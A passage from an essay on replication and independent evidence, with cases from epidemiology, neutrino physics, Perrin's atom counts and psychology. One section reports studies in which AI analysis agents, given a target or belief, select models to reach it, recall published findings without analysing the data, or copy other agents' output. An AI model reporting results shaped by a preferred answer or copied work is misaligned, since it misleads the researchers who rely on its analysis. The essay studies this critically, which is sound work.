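The narrow interval around 0.56 accounted for chance but not for the biases that the observational studies shared. Women who took hormones tended to be better off and healthier to begin with, and they had to see a doctor to get a prescription. In the 1980s, Diana Petitti and colleagues found that hormone users were also less likely to die from accidents, suicide and homicide. Hormones are unlikely to prevent those deaths, so this negative control suggested that users and non-users differed in other ways that affected their risk of death.

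Later reanalyses partly reconciled the two kinds of study. Many of the cohort analyses had compared women already taking hormones with women who weren't. In the trial, the extra risk was greatest in the first year, and women who had a heart attack soon after starting would often have been missing from a group of established users. In 2008, Miguel Hernán and colleagues reanalysed the Nurses' Health Study, one of the most influential cohorts, as if it were a trial, counting from when each woman started treatment. The hazard ratio was 1.42 in the first two years and 0.96 over the whole follow-up, although both confidence intervals included 1. They attributed most of the remaining difference from the trial to how long after menopause the women started treatment and to the length of follow-up.

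A new analysis of old data changed the conclusion here because Hernán and colleagues dropped an assumption that the earlier analyses shared. Another twenty analyses of established users would probably have produced the same result as the earlier ones. The trial also helped, because it had already shown where to look.

### AI analysts with a preferred answer

Two AI agents gave Fa and Culjak opposite conclusions about vitamin D from the same American health survey, as instructed. One was told to find that higher vitamin D goes with fewer depressive symptoms, and the other was told to find no such association.

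The two results conflict less than the conclusions suggest. The first agent estimated that symptoms fall by 0.045 points on a 27-point scale for every 10 nanomoles per litre of extra vitamin D, with an interval from 0.023 to 0.068. The second estimated a rise of 0.005 points for the same increase, with an interval from a fall of 0.050 to a rise of 0.060. That interval includes the first agent's estimate, so the second result is less precise but doesn't contradict the first. Much of the difference also came from the agents' instructions. The first agent had to use the survey's sampling weights and adjust for income, education and smoking, among other things. The second had to ignore the survey design, adjust for little more than age and sex, and restrict the sample.

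The experiment still shows why a report from an agent with a target is weak evidence. If an agent would report an association with about the same probability whether or not one exists, the likelihood ratio of its report is close to 1, and reports from a hundred more agents with the same instructions would not improve it.

Miao, Pritchard and Zou (2026), in *The Agentic Garden of Forking Paths*, tried a subtler version. They gave agents a short statement of belief, for example that immigration erodes support for the welfare state, and told them to analyse the data rigorously, without asking for a particular result. Each agent tried 100 statistical models in ten rounds and chose one to report. On the immigration question, the reported estimates of agents given opposing beliefs differed by an average of 0.020, compared with 0.028 between human teams with opposing views. The agents' conclusions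 also diverged on questions about coffee, social media and gut bacteria.

In a scrambling control, Miao and colleagues randomly broke the link between immigration and attitudes to welfare. The agents still reached opposing conclusions, with a gap of 0.008. Since those data contained no real association, the gap must have come from how the agents explored and selected their models.

Reviewers had trouble spotting this. An AI reviewer passed 86% of the reports. Panels of human experts reviewed a sample of 40, and for 78% of those, most of the panel found no major error. Each analysis took about 15 minutes and cost $1.68, so twenty reports in favour of either view would cost about $34. A reader who saw only those twenty might take them for strong agreement.

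In the study by Bertran and colleagues, describing a hypothesis as plausible or implausible had a modest effect. Agents told to look for supporting results differed much more from sceptical ones. The share of analyses that supported the hypothesis differed by 34 to 66 percentage points between the most sceptical and the most confirmation-seeking instructions, depending on the dataset. Belief alone mattered more in the study by Miao and colleagues, probably in part because the agents had 100 models to choose from. Agents with opposing beliefs got nearly identical results in the first round, and the gap grew as they continued.

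Bertran and colleagues also found a shared flaw specific to language models. In pilot runs on the red-card data, some agents recalled the published findings from their training instead of analysing the dataset. These agents could have agreed with the original study, and with one another, without providing any new evidence.

Miao and colleagues propose reporting an "m-value", the probability that another reasonable analysis of the same data would give a claim at least as extreme. When they applied it to the human immigration analyses, 13.5% fell in the most extreme 5% of the range. The m-value is a useful check for selective reporting, but it cannot reveal a flaw shared by every reasonable analysis, because a result with that flaw would look typical.

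### 150 agents and one stock-market dataset

AI analysts disagree even without a preferred answer. Cui and Alexander (2026), in *Same Prompt, Different Outcomes*, ran 480 attempts at one data-analysis task and found that the same model with the same instructions and settings could produce different estimates. The estimates fell into clusters, apparently because the models prepared the data in different ways.

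Gao and Xiao studied such choices on a larger scale. They gave ten years of trading records for a large American stock fund to 150 AI agents, 100 running Anthropic's Sonnet 4.6 and 50 running its Opus 4.6. Each agent worked alone on six hypotheses based on Menkveld and colleagues' study.

For some questions, one choice accounted for nearly all the disagreement. Agents that measured trading volume in dollars found that it rose 6.1% a year, while those that counted shares found that it fell 4.6% a year, and this choice explained 95% of the variation in the estimates. Both answers can be correct because the price of a share rose over the period, so the analysts were again answering different questions. For another hypothesis, whether agents took the logarithm of a quantity explained 88% of the variation. For two others, no single choice explained more than 17%.

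The agents used a narrower range of methods than people had. All 150 fitted a straight-line trend, and none calculated relative changes from one period to the next, which 58% of the human teams had done. Gao and Xiao point out, though, that the wording of the instructions may have encouraged trends. The choice of method also depended heavily on the model. To measure market efficiency, 87% of the Sonnet agents used one family of measures, and every Opus agent used another. Fifty more Opus agents would probably have made the same choice as the first fifty, whether or not it was a good one.

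Gao and Xiao then had AI reviewers comment on each report and let the agents revise. Of the agents, 42% changed a measure, but the spread of results stayed almost the same because their results were no more likely to move towards the middle than away from it.

Showing each agent the five top-rated reports had a much larger effect. Within the families of measures on which agents converged, the spread fell by 80% to 99%. Much of this was imitation. On market efficiency, 71% of the agents using one kind of measure switched to the kind in the top-rated reports. On volume, 87% of the agents that had used dollars switched to shares, while 68% of those that had used shares switched to dollars. Switching in both directions is hard to explain as a response to good arguments. The final reports on market efficiency agreed much more closely than the first ones, but the agents had collected no new data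 and had mostly copied one another.

Because of this risk, Gao and Xiao kept the agents in isolated computing environments during the first stage. In trial runs without isolation, agents had found and copied other agents' output.

### An audit of ten published papers

Researchers can also do a multiverse analysis, in which they list the defensible options at each step and run every combination. Gao and Xiao divided this work among separate agents, so that the agent proposing options did not judge their validity and another agent checked the code. They applied the system to ten papers from a management journal and ran 1,755 combinations in all.

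The agents reproduced the original estimates in all ten papers, but some conclusions held up much better than others. In two papers, no valid combination gave a significant result in the published direction. In another, 78% of valid combinations did for one outcome and 7% for a second. The direction of an effect usually held up better than its statistical significance. In Paper C (Gao and Xiao withhold the titles), 95% of the combinations had the published sign but only 3% were significant, mainly because the original analysis had treated observations as more independent than they were. Five papers included an explicit assurance about robustness that their own data did not support.

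Paper J shows that agreement among analyses can be weak evidence. Of its 192 analyses, 91 supported the published claim. But 90 of those 91 failed a negative control because they also showed an apparent effect before the treatment could have had one. Without that control, the claim might have looked moderately strong, since almost half of the reasonable analyses supported it.

The verdict on a paper can also depend on which options are listed. When Gao and Xiao repeated the whole audit with a model from another company, the overall verdict was the same for six of the ten papers. In the cases they observed, when one model's list omitted an important option, the paper looked more robust than it did with that option included. The ten papers were not a random sample, so the audit cannot be used to estimate how common fragile results are.

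Gao and Xiao (2026), in *An AI-Powered Multiverse Analysis of Empirical Finance Research*, later extended the approach to 324 finance papers. On average, 68% of the combinations kept the published sign, and 25% kept it with a p-value below 0.10. They caution that a credible study need not pass every check, since a true effect can lose significance when an option adds noise. Among results they could reproduce, the share of analyses supporting the paper's claim fell from 81% for the original analyses to 64% for those with one choice changed and 47% for those with three or more changed. A reanalysis that copies most of the original choices is therefore a fairly easy test to pass.

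### Do different language models make different mistakes?

If agents built on one model share its tendencies, using several models helps only to the extent that the models make different mistakes. Researchers have mostly measured how much their mistakes differ with multiple-choice questions.

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) compares 2,485 pairs of models. When both models in a typical pair were wrong, they gave the same wrong answer about 60% of the time. If a question has three equally likely wrong options, chance would produce 33%. Models from the same company shared errors slightly more often, by about 2 percentage points, so choosing models from different companies removed little of the overlap. More accurate models also agreed more when they were wrong. Shashwat Goel and colleagues reported a similar trend in 2025, and found that language models acting as judges favour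 models that resemble them.

In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote among 15 models was right on 84.3% of the questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. At least one model had the correct answer on 98.4% of the questions, but that answer often lost the vote. If 15 models were each right 80% of the time and made independent errors, their majority would be right more than 99% of the time.

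Some of this overlap comes from the questions rather than the models, because a cleverly written wrong option will attract many test-takers, however different they are. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) therefore compares each pair's agreement with the agreement expected from how often other models choose the same wrong option. That adjustment matters for explaining the errors, but shared errors will mislead someone relying on a vote whatever their cause.

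Models' confidence does not reliably indicate whether an answer they agree on is wrong. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026) reports that an OpenAI model and several Anthropic models were often confident in the wrong answers they shared, and that four models all missed 6 of 46 difficult science questions. The test was small and exploratory, and one comparison, based on only 12 shared errors, was not statistically significant.

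These percentages come from exam questions and may not carry over to data analysis, where an agent can run code and check its work. Gao and Xiao's work still gives some reason to mix models. When they repeated the stock-market task with 35 OpenAI agents, 34 measured volume in shares, compared with 60 of the 150 Anthropic agents. Using only the OpenAI agents would have almost hidden that there was a choice about how to measure volume.

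### What agreement does rule out

Agreement does provide good evidence against one rival explanation, that a result depends on a particular analyst's choices or mistakes. This is a serious possibility in many fields. Suppose analysts have so much freedom that they support a false claim 30% of the time instead of 5%, even without a shared flaw. One supporting analysis then has a likelihood ratio of only 2.1, while five that agree have a ratio of 4.9. The ceiling is still 5, but agreement now accounts for more than half of the distance to it.

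In Gao and Xiao's Paper A, for example, all 216 combinations gave a positive effect, so a critic can no longer say that the positive result came from choosing a convenient sample or outcome. The audit also suggested that the effect was about half the published size, because the original analysis had adjusted for variables that the treatment could have changed.

For the same reason, a second analysis is often most useful when its result differs from the first. In the model, a second supporting analysis raises the likelihood ratio from 4.1 to 4.9, but one that fails to support the claim lowers it to 1.6. Analysts can only provide this warning if they make their analytic choices before seeing one another's results.

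## Why is replication from a different starting point stronger evidence?

A study that starts from different data or a different instrument may have its own faults, but it is less likely to share those of the original study. If it also supports the claim, the original study's faults become a much less likely explanation of the result.

Researchers can change several things when they replicate a study. The last row of the table concerns the identifying assumption, which is what they must assume about how the data arose to treat a correlation as a causal effect.

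| What changes | Flaw this can remove | Example for vitamin D and depression |
|---|---|---|
| Sample | Chance, or a quirk in who took part | A cohort recruited in a different way |
| Setting | A common cause peculiar to one place | A country where healthy and ill people get equal amounts of sun |
| Instrument | A miscalibrated or broken device | A different blood test |
| Code | A programming error | A program written afresh from the published method |
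| Team | Shared habits, expectations and unreported choices | Researchers with no stake in the first result |
| Model | Errors built into one statistical or language model | A curve in place of a straight line, or an AI agent built on another company's model |
| Identifying assumption | A false belief about how the data arose | A randomised trial, which doesn't assume that people with low and high vitamin D are otherwise alike |

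Changing one part of a study does not fix flaws in the other parts. A new team that reuses the old code inherits its bugs, and a new cohort of volunteers may have the same selection problem as the old one. Readers therefore learn very little from the label "independent replication" unless they know what changed.

### Two studies and one possible flaw

The shared-flaw model can show how much a new starting point is worth. The probabilities are the same as before: 0.9 for supporting a true claim or, with the flaw, a false one, 0.2 for the flaw, and 0.05 for supporting a false claim by mistake. Now suppose there are two such studies, and let $k$ be the probability that the second is flawed if the first is. When both support the claim, the likelihood ratio is

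$$\frac{0.9^2}{0.2k\,(0.9^2)+0.4(1-k)(0.9\times 0.05)+(0.6+0.2k)(0.05^2)}=\frac{0.81}{0.0195+0.1445\,k}.$$

The three terms in the first denominator represent the ways two studies can both support a false claim. Both may be flawed, one may be flawed and the other mistaken, or both may be mistaken.

| If the first study is flawed, the second is flawed | Likelihood ratio | Probability of the claim, from even odds |
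|---|---|---|
| Always ($k=1$) | 4.9 | 83% |
| Half the time ($k=0.5$) | 8.8 | 90% |
| No more often than otherwise ($k=0.2$) | 16.7 | 94% |
| Never ($k=0$) | 41.5 | 98% |

When the flaws are unrelated, the ceiling of 5 also disappears, and a third supporting study raises the ratio from 16.7 to 68.

The second study doesn't need to be especially good. Suppose it would detect a true effect only 60% of the time and has a 30% chance of a flaw unrelated to the first study's. If it supports the claim, the two studies together have a ratio of 11.4, more than twice what a perfect copy of the first study could give.

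A failed replication is also more informative when it starts from a different point. If the second study doesn't support the claim, the likelihood ratio for the pair is 1.6 when it shares the first study's flaw and 0.52 when its flaws are unrelated. In the second case, someone who began with even odds should now think the claim is probably false.

Researchers can't observe $k$, so they have to estimate it by tracing which parts of the two studies come from the same source, and they can easily miss one.

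### Neutrinos that seemed to outrun light

In September 2011, physicists working on OPERA, a detector under the Gran Sasso mountain in Italy, announced that neutrinos from CERN, the European particle physics laboratory 730 kilometres away, were arriving too early. Light would take about 2.4 milliseconds to cover the distance, and the neutrinos seemed to take about 60 nanoseconds less. The result was based on more than 15,000 neutrinos, so chance was a very poor explanation. CERN's *OPERA experiment reports anomaly in flight time of neutrinos* records that the physicists had spent months looking for a fault in their instruments without finding one, and that they asked for independent measurements.

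One rival explanation was an error in how the physicists matched departures to arrivals. CERN sent out protons in pulses lasting 10,500 nanoseconds, and any proton in a pulse might have produced the neutrino that OPERA detected. The physicists therefore compared the overall shape of the pulses with the pattern of arrivals. A small error in that comparison could have produced a shift of 60 nanoseconds.

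In October and November 2011, CERN sent 3-nanosecond pulses, 524 nanoseconds apart, so that each neutrino could be traced to its own pulse. OPERA detected 20 usable neutrinos, which again seemed to arrive about 62 nanoseconds early. This was a good test of the matching method and largely ruled it out as the cause. But the physicists had used the same clocks, cables and detector. A timing fault and a real effect both predicted another early arrival, so the likelihood ratio between those two explanations was 1.

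The OPERA researchers had reasons to trust their timing. National measurement institutes in Switzerland and Germany had checked the satellite link that synchronised the clocks at the two sites. *Measurement of the neutrino velocity with the OPERA detector* (Adam, Agafonova and colleagues, 2011; later corrected) also describes two measurements of the delay in an 8.3-kilometre optical fibre that carried the time signal underground. The researchers sent signals both ways in 2006 and carried an atomic clock between the two ends in 2007, and the methods agreed. In December 2011 they measured the delay again and found it 73 nanoseconds longer.

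By February 2012 the OPERA team suspected two faults, one of which would have made the neutrinos look early and the other late. Before the team had confirmed either, Antonello, Aprili and colleagues (2012) reported in *Measurement of the neutrino velocity with the ICARUS detector* that ICARUS, a second detector in the same laboratory, had timed seven neutrinos from the same short pulses. On average these arrived 0.3 nanoseconds before light would have, with a statistical uncertainty of 4.9 nanoseconds and a systematic uncertainty of 9.0.

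If the errors are normally distributed, that result is about 7 million times as probable at the speed of light as at the speed OPERA had reported. That ratio is too large to take literally, because ICARUS could have had a fault too. If there was even a 1% chance of a fault that would have hidden an early arrival, the ratio can't exceed 100. But a ratio of 100 would still be much stronger evidence on this question than OPERA's own repeat could provide, even though the repeat had almost three times as many neutrinos.

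ICARUS was only partly a new starting point. It used the same beam, monitor at CERN and satellite link as OPERA, but had its own detector and electronics and a newly measured fibre delay. If it had also found an early arrival, the satellite link would still have been a plausible source of error. Because the two results differed, the fault was probably in something the experiments didn't share.

The fault was a badly connected optical cable. Less light was reaching the receiver on OPERA's master clock, so the receiver's slow electronics registered each time signal late. The physicists' 2006 and 2007 measurements were correct at the time, but both relied on the delay staying the same afterwards. The clock's oscillator also ran slightly fast, which hid part of the error. After Adam and colleagues corrected for both faults, the early arrival fell from 57.8 nanoseconds to 6.5, which is well within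 the uncertainty.

Physicists used muons from cosmic rays, rather than the beam from CERN, to work out when the cable had come loose. Some of these particles travel almost horizontally through the mountain and cross OPERA and then LVD, another detector about 160 metres away. The time difference between the two detectors shifted by 73 nanoseconds, give or take 9, around August 2008 and shifted back in December 2011, when someone reconnected the cable. In May 2012, ICARUS timed 25 more neutrinos and found that their travel time differed from that of light by 0.10 nanoseconds, with a systematic uncertainty of 2.39, according to *Precision measurement of the neutrino velocity with the ICARUS detector* (2012). OPERA, LVD and a fourth detector, Borexino, also found speeds consistent with that of light.

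Two other tests had starting points even further from OPERA's. The physicists Andrew Cohen and Sheldon Glashow argued that neutrinos travelling faster than light should lose energy by producing pairs of electrons and positrons. ICARUS looked for such pairs and found none, which limited any excess speed to about a thousandth of OPERA's figure. That test needed no clock, but it relied on Cohen and Glashow's theory. MINOS, an American experiment with its own beam, detector and clocks, had earlier measured an excess speed of 51 parts per million, with an uncertainty of 29. That result is about 3 times as probable if OPERA was right as if neutrinos travel at the speed of light. The MINOS measurement was therefore too imprecise to help much, and it weakly favoured the wrong answer.

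### Perrin and the number of molecules

Around 1900, some scientists still regarded atoms as a convenient fiction. The physicist Jean Perrin argued that atoms were real by comparing separate measurements of Avogadro's number, the number of molecules in a mole of a substance (18 grams of water, for example).

In one of his experiments, Perrin suspended tiny grains of resin in water and counted them at different heights under a microscope. If water molecules keep knocking the grains about, the grains should thin out with height as the air does:

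$$\frac{n(h)}{n(0)}=e^{-N m g h/RT}.$$

Here $n(h)$ is the number of grains at height $h$, $m$ is the mass of a grain minus the mass of water it displaces, $g$ is the acceleration due to gravity, $R$ is the gas constant and $T$ is the temperature. Perrin could measure or look up everything except Avogadro's number, $N$, so he could solve for it.

In his 1913 book *Les Atomes*, Jean Perrin listed thirteen values for Avogadro's number. They came from Brownian motion (the jittering of small particles in a liquid), the viscosity of gases, the scattering of light, the spectrum of hot bodies, the electric charge on droplets, and radioactivity. They ranged from about 60 to 75 times $10^{22}$, and the modern value is 60.2. Misjudging the size of the resin grains he used to study Brownian motion could have made some of the values from that method wrong, but it could not have affected the value based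 on how much helium radium gives off.

If molecules did not exist, there would be no obvious reason for these numbers to agree. Suppose that each method could then have given any value within a factor of ten, with equal probability on a logarithmic scale. Thirteen independent values would fall this close together about once in 100 billion tries. That figure overstates the evidence because four of the values came from Brownian motion and four from radioactivity, and values in the same group shared assumptions. Six independent methods would agree this closely about once in 20,000 tries. The factor of ten is my assumption. A sceptic could choose a narrower range, but it would have to be very narrow for the agreement to look unremarkable.

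### Why variety helps

Philosophers have explained the value of varied evidence in several ways. Colin Howson and Peter Urbach looked at how predictable each result is from the ones before it. If a hypothesis $H$ implies a second result $e_2$, then learning that result after the first multiplies the probability of $H$ by

$$\frac{P(H\mid e_1,e_2)}{P(H\mid e_1)}=\frac{1}{P(e_2\mid e_1)}.$$

A second result adds very little evidence if it was already nearly certain. After OPERA's first measurement, most physicists would have expected the same apparatus to find another early arrival, but they would have been very surprised if ICARUS had found one.

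Paul Horwich's more direct explanation in *Probability and Evidence* (1982) is that varied evidence tends to rule out more rival hypotheses. For example, measurements at widely spaced points exclude more possible curves than the same number bunched together.

William Wimsatt (1981) called a finding robust if people can detect, measure or derive it in several independent ways. He also warned that robustness can be an illusion, as with a group of mathematical models that all seemed to show that natural selection between groups was unimportant. Michael Wade had found that the models shared simplifying assumptions that made group selection look weak, so their agreement was poor evidence about real populations.

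The account in these sections is closest to Jonah Schupbach's in *Robustness Analysis as Explanatory Reasoning* (2018). He argues that a new method adds support when its result discriminates between the favoured explanation and a rival that earlier results had not ruled out. His example is Brownian motion. When Robert Brown saw particles from pollen jittering in water in 1827, one possible explanation was that they were alive. Brown then tried powdered glass and rock, which jittered too. This ruled out that explanation, which testing another hundred species of pollen would not have done.

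An advantage of this account is that it lets a method be independent in one respect and not in another. OPERA's short pulses were a new starting point for testing the matching method, but not for testing the timing. The order of the tests also matters, because once the short pulses had ruled out an error in the matching method, testing it again would have added very little. The account assumes that somebody has thought of the rival explanation, so it doesn't escape Duhem's second objection. A very different method can sometimes expose a flaw that nobody has listed, so variety is valuable even when we can't say exactly what it might rule out.

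### When more independence gives weaker support

Luc Bovens and Stephan Hartmann (2003) showed that varied evidence can be weaker than a repeat. In their model, an instrument is either reliable or gives random answers. Suppose it has a 20% chance of being reliable. If it is reliable, it is always right; otherwise, it reads "yes" 20% of the time regardless of the truth. One "yes" then has a likelihood ratio of 0.36/0.16, or 2.25. The table gives the ratios for two "yes" readings.

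| Source of the two positive reports | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|
| Two separate instruments | 5.1 |
| One instrument, whose answers are random each time if it is unreliable | 7.3 |
| One instrument, which gets stuck on one answer if it is unreliable | 2.25 |

In the second row, repeating the test with the same instrument gives stronger evidence than using a new one. An unreliable instrument of this kind rarely gives two positive results in a row, so one that does is probably reliable. With two separate instruments, each has given only one positive result, which is weaker evidence that either is reliable.

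This is a counterexample to the rule that more varied evidence is always better, but it fits the idea that a result is stronger evidence the less probable it is under the rival explanations. The main rival here is that the instrument gives random results, and repeating the measurement with the same instrument is a good test of that. In the third row, the instrument has a constant fault, like OPERA's cable, so repeating the measurement with it is useless.

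In a similar reply, François Claveau (2013) found that varied evidence does better than a repeat if unreliable sources are consistently biased instead of random. But he also found that among partly independent sources, more independence doesn't always mean stronger support. For example, two instruments might be either both reliable or both biased, perhaps because one laboratory made them, while the direction of each one's bias is independent of the other's. With the numbers above, two positive reports from these instruments have a likelihood ratio of 7.3, compared with 5.1 for fully separate instruments. Their agreement is stronger evidence even though they are less independent, because biased instruments would often have disagreed. The strength of the evidence depends most on how likely the flaws are to produce the same wrong answer.

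Jacob Stegenga objects that different methods usually disagree in practice, and that we have no good rule for combining their results when they do. The neutrino case is a partial reply. Because OPERA and ICARUS disagreed, physicists knew roughly where to look for the fault, and they could then open the apparatus and find it. Medical researchers often can't do this, and may be left arguing about which of dozens of conflicting studies to trust. I think Stegenga is right that this problem has no general solution.

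Robert Hudson doubts that agreement among methods matters much in science. He argues that Perrin trusted his own experiments with grains more than the other methods and used them to judge the rest. In his view, scientists are better off improving their most reliable method, or running a test targeted at a particular doubt, than collecting results from less reliable methods. This is good advice when one method is clearly better than the others. But a targeted test looks much like the kind of new method Schupbach recommends, so their disagreement is largely about whether to call it robustness.

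### Biases that run in opposite directions

Epidemiologists apply these ideas in a method called triangulation. Lawlor, Tilling and Davey Smith (2017), in *Triangulation in aetiological epidemiology*, define it as combining approaches whose main sources of bias are different and largely unrelated. The approaches must address the same causal question. Researchers should state the main biases of each approach and, where they can, the direction in which each bias pushes the result, and should also account for how long people were exposed and at what age.

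Ideally, some of the biases run in opposite directions. Suppose researchers want to know whether something in people's diet causes bowel cancer. If they compare patients with healthy people, patients may over-report foods they blame for their illness, which exaggerates the effect. If they compare them with patients who have other cancers, the food may have helped to cause those cancers too, which hides part of the effect. Let $\tau$ be the true effect, and let $b_A$ and $b_B$ be the sizes of the two biases, neither of them negative. Apart from chance,

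$$A=\tau+b_A,\qquad B=\tau-b_B,\qquad\text{so}\qquad A-B=b_A+b_B.$$

If one study's bias exaggerates the effect and the other's understates it, the true effect must lie between the two estimates, and if the estimates are equal, both biases must be zero. If both biases exaggerate the effect, by $b_A$ and $b_B$, the estimates differ by $b_A-b_B$, which is zero whenever the biases are equal, however large they are.

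Lawlor and colleagues don't count using several statistical methods on one dataset as triangulation, because an unmeasured common cause would bias all the results. Two studies that look very different can also share a flaw. Statins lower LDL cholesterol by blocking an enzyme, and some people carry variants of the gene for that enzyme that have a similar effect. A randomised trial of statins and a genetic study of those variants might both suggest that LDL cholesterol causes heart disease. But if blocking the enzyme also protects the heart in some other way, that benefit will look like an effect of lower LDL cholesterol in both studies. Lawlor and colleagues would therefore use variants in unrelated genes for the genetic study.

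Approaches can disagree even when none of them is biased. Lawlor and colleagues compare estimates from genetic studies, cohorts and drug trials of how much lower blood pressure reduces heart disease. The genetic estimate was the largest and the trial estimate the smallest, although the known biases should have exaggerated the trial and cohort estimates. This is probably because people with the genetic variants had lower blood pressure for about 55 years on average, compared with 13 years in the cohorts and less than 5 in the trials.

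Researchers have since tried to combine such results numerically by judging the size and direction of each study's biases, adjusting the estimates, and averaging them. In one application, trials and a genetic study had found no effect of beta-carotene on heart disease (relative risks of 1.00 and 1.02), while cohort studies had found a relative risk of 0.83 among people who consumed a lot of it. After the adjustments, all three approaches agreed, with a combined relative risk of 1.01. However, the people who set the adjustments usually know which approach disagrees with the others, so agreement after adjustment is weaker evidence than agreement before it.

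Gutierrez, Glymour and Davey Smith (2025), in *Evidence Triangulation in Health Research*, recommend identifying the most important weaknesses of the existing studies and then looking for evidence that doesn't share them. Participants at a workshop recorded in the National Academies' *Triangulation in Environmental Epidemiology for EPA Human Health Assessments* (2022) said this approach is hard to standardise. One of them, the statistician Eric Tchetgen Tchetgen, also raised the problem of unpublished null results. If journals prefer positive findings from every kind of study, the published trials, cohorts and genetic studies may all agree because of that preference.

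### Breastfeeding in Britain and Brazil

In rich countries, breastfed children tend to be slimmer and to score higher on intelligence tests. But better-off mothers there are more likely to breastfeed, and their children may be slimmer and score higher for other reasons. Adjusting statistically for family advantages helps, but researchers can't measure all of them.

Brion, Lawlor and colleagues (2011), in *What are the causal effects of breastfeeding on IQ*, tested this rival explanation by comparing about 5,000 children around Bristol with about 1,000 in Pelotas, a city in southern Brazil where richer and poorer mothers breastfed at similar rates. An effect of breastfeeding itself should appear in both places, whereas an association explained by family advantage should weaken or vanish in Pelotas.

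The table shows how different the two places were. The first three rows compare the children of the most and least educated mothers. The next two are my rough estimates of how much breastfed children would differ from other children because of their mothers' education alone, before any adjustment.

| | Bristol | Pelotas |
|---|---|---|
| Odds ratio for breastfeeding at 3 months | 13.0 | 1.5 |
| Difference in body mass index (BMI) | −0.84 | +1.25 |
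| Difference in IQ | +21.2 | +20.9 |
| Expected BMI difference from education alone | −0.17 | +0.04 |
| Expected IQ difference from education alone | +4.2 | +0.7 |
| BMI with longer breastfeeding | Lower | No clear difference, perhaps higher |
| IQ with longer breastfeeding | Higher | Higher, by a similar amount |

The BMI results fit the pattern we would expect from family advantage, including the hint of a reversal in Pelotas, where children of educated mothers were heavier. The IQ results don't fit that pattern. Educated mothers had higher-scoring children in both cities, but Bristol was the only city where they were much more likely to breastfeed, so education should have produced a far smaller association in Pelotas.

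The BMI result from Pelotas might, on its own, reflect the smaller sample there. Brion and colleagues therefore compared Bristol with five cohorts from low- and middle-income countries, which together had about 10,000 children, and found clearer evidence of a difference.

PROBIT, a randomised trial, provides a further starting point. Researchers assigned 17,046 mothers in Belarus and their babies to a programme promoting breastfeeding or to usual care. The programme greatly increased breastfeeding but made no difference to the children's BMI at six and a half or eleven and a half. Lawlor and colleagues point out that the trial's most likely bias was towards finding a lower BMI, because a programme that encouraged healthy habits in general should have made the children slimmer. The trial also found no difference in blood pressure, according to *Infant Nutrition and Later Health*. This matches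 the lack of a strong association in Pelotas.

Lawlor and colleagues added a negative control. In the Bristol cohort, breastfed children were less likely to be obese at seven, but their parents were also less likely, by about the same margin, to report pigeons getting into the house, and more likely to report mice. Since breastfeeding can hardly affect whether pigeons get into a house, this suggests that the two groups of families lived in different circumstances. Comparisons between siblings were too imprecise to add much. Altogether, there is good evidence that breastfeeding has little or no effect on later BMI.

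The case for an effect on IQ is weaker, although the trial and both cohorts found differences in the same direction. *Association between breastfeeding and intelligence, educational attainment, and income* (Victora, Horta and colleagues, 2015) cites a difference of 7.5 IQ points in PROBIT at age six and a half. That figure is for verbal IQ, and the doctors who tested the children knew which programme each family had been offered. When PROBIT's researchers tested the children again at 16, they found no clear difference in overall scores and a verbal difference of only about 1.4 points.

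In an older cohort from Pelotas, Victora and colleagues also found that people who had been breastfed for longer had higher IQs at age 30. This shows that the association can last into adulthood, but because the cohort is from the same city, it is a weaker test of the confounding than a cohort from elsewhere would be.

The mother's intelligence remains a rival explanation. According to *To what extent does confounding explain the association*, mothers who score higher tend to breastfeed for longer, and their children tend to score higher too. Brion and colleagues measured mothers' education but not their intelligence, so the comparison with Pelotas makes this explanation less likely but doesn't exclude it. Randomisation removes this confounding from PROBIT, but the testers knew which group each child was in, which could have biased the scores. No single flaw easily explains both results,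 so some effect of breastfeeding on IQ seems more likely than not, though it may be much smaller than 7.5 points.

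## When is an exact repeat the better choice?

Changing the starting point is most useful when a result is stable enough to need explaining, and many published results are not. If a finding may be a fluke, or may have been published only because it was positive, the simplest check is to collect new data with the original procedure. Psychologists usually call this direct replication. They have argued for more than a decade about whether to do this or to test the same idea with a different method, which they call conceptual replication.

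### Failures that nobody counts

Supporters of a claim have few excuses when an exact repeat with plenty of participants fails, but if the failed study used a new task, a new measure and a new kind of participant, they can blame any of those changes. Duhem's first objection applies here too, because each change adds an auxiliary assumption.

Suppose the original method supports a true claim 90% of the time and a false one 5% of the time. A new method has a 50% chance of being suitable. If it is suitable, it works as well as the original. If not, it gives a positive result 5% of the time, whether or not the claim is true. The new method therefore supports a true claim 47.5% of the time (0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.05 = 0.475).

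| Result | Likelihood ratio, exact repeat | Likelihood ratio, new method |
|---|---|---|
| Supports the claim | 0.9/0.05 = 18 | 0.475/0.05 = 9.5 |
| Doesn't support it | 0.1/0.95 = 0.11 | 0.525/0.95 = 0.55 |

Someone who starts with even odds should give the claim a probability of about 10% after a failed exact repeat, but 36% after a failure with the new method. (The table ignores shared flaws, which an exact repeat can't detect.) Researchers are therefore right to treat a failure with the new method as weak evidence, but it is a mistake to treat it as no evidence and leave it unpublished.

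Pashler and Harris (2012), in *Is the Replicability Crisis Overblown?*, answered colleagues who thought frequent conceptual replications made exact ones unnecessary. They argued that publication bias makes conceptual replications misleading, because researchers publish the successes as support for the idea and forget the failures. A field can therefore build up a varied literature on an effect that doesn't exist.

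If researchers keep trying new methods until ten have worked, ten successes will appear whether the claim is true or false, so the likelihood ratio of the published record is 1. A reader who treated the ten as independent tests would multiply the odds by 9.5 ten times, a factor of about 6 billion. The useful evidence is the number of attempts, which would average 21 if the claim is true and 200 if it is false. But if analysts have enough freedom to support a false claim 30% of the time, they need only about 33 attempts to get ten successes.

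The ten studies may use different tasks, instruments and teams, but journals selected them all in the same way. With 30 people in each of two groups, a difference must be at least 0.52 standard deviations to be statistically significant. If journals accept only significant results, every published study of that size will report an effect at least that large, however small the true effect is.

### Ego depletion

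In 1998, Roy Baumeister and colleagues proposed that self-control draws on a limited resource, so using it on one task leaves less for the next. They called this ego depletion. In their best-known experiment, students who had to eat radishes while resisting chocolate gave up on unsolvable puzzles after about 8 minutes, compared with 19 for students allowed the chocolate. Other researchers reported similar effects with many pairs of tasks. In 2010, Martin Hagger and colleagues pooled 198 published tests and found an average effect of 0.62 standard deviations.

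In 2015, Evan Carter and colleagues found a sign of selective publication in that literature, even though it had looked like a model of varied evidence. Smaller studies tended to report larger effects. When the team corrected for this, the average effect was close to zero. But the correction depended on its own statistical assumptions, and a reanalysis could not recover the missing studies, so the question remained unsettled.

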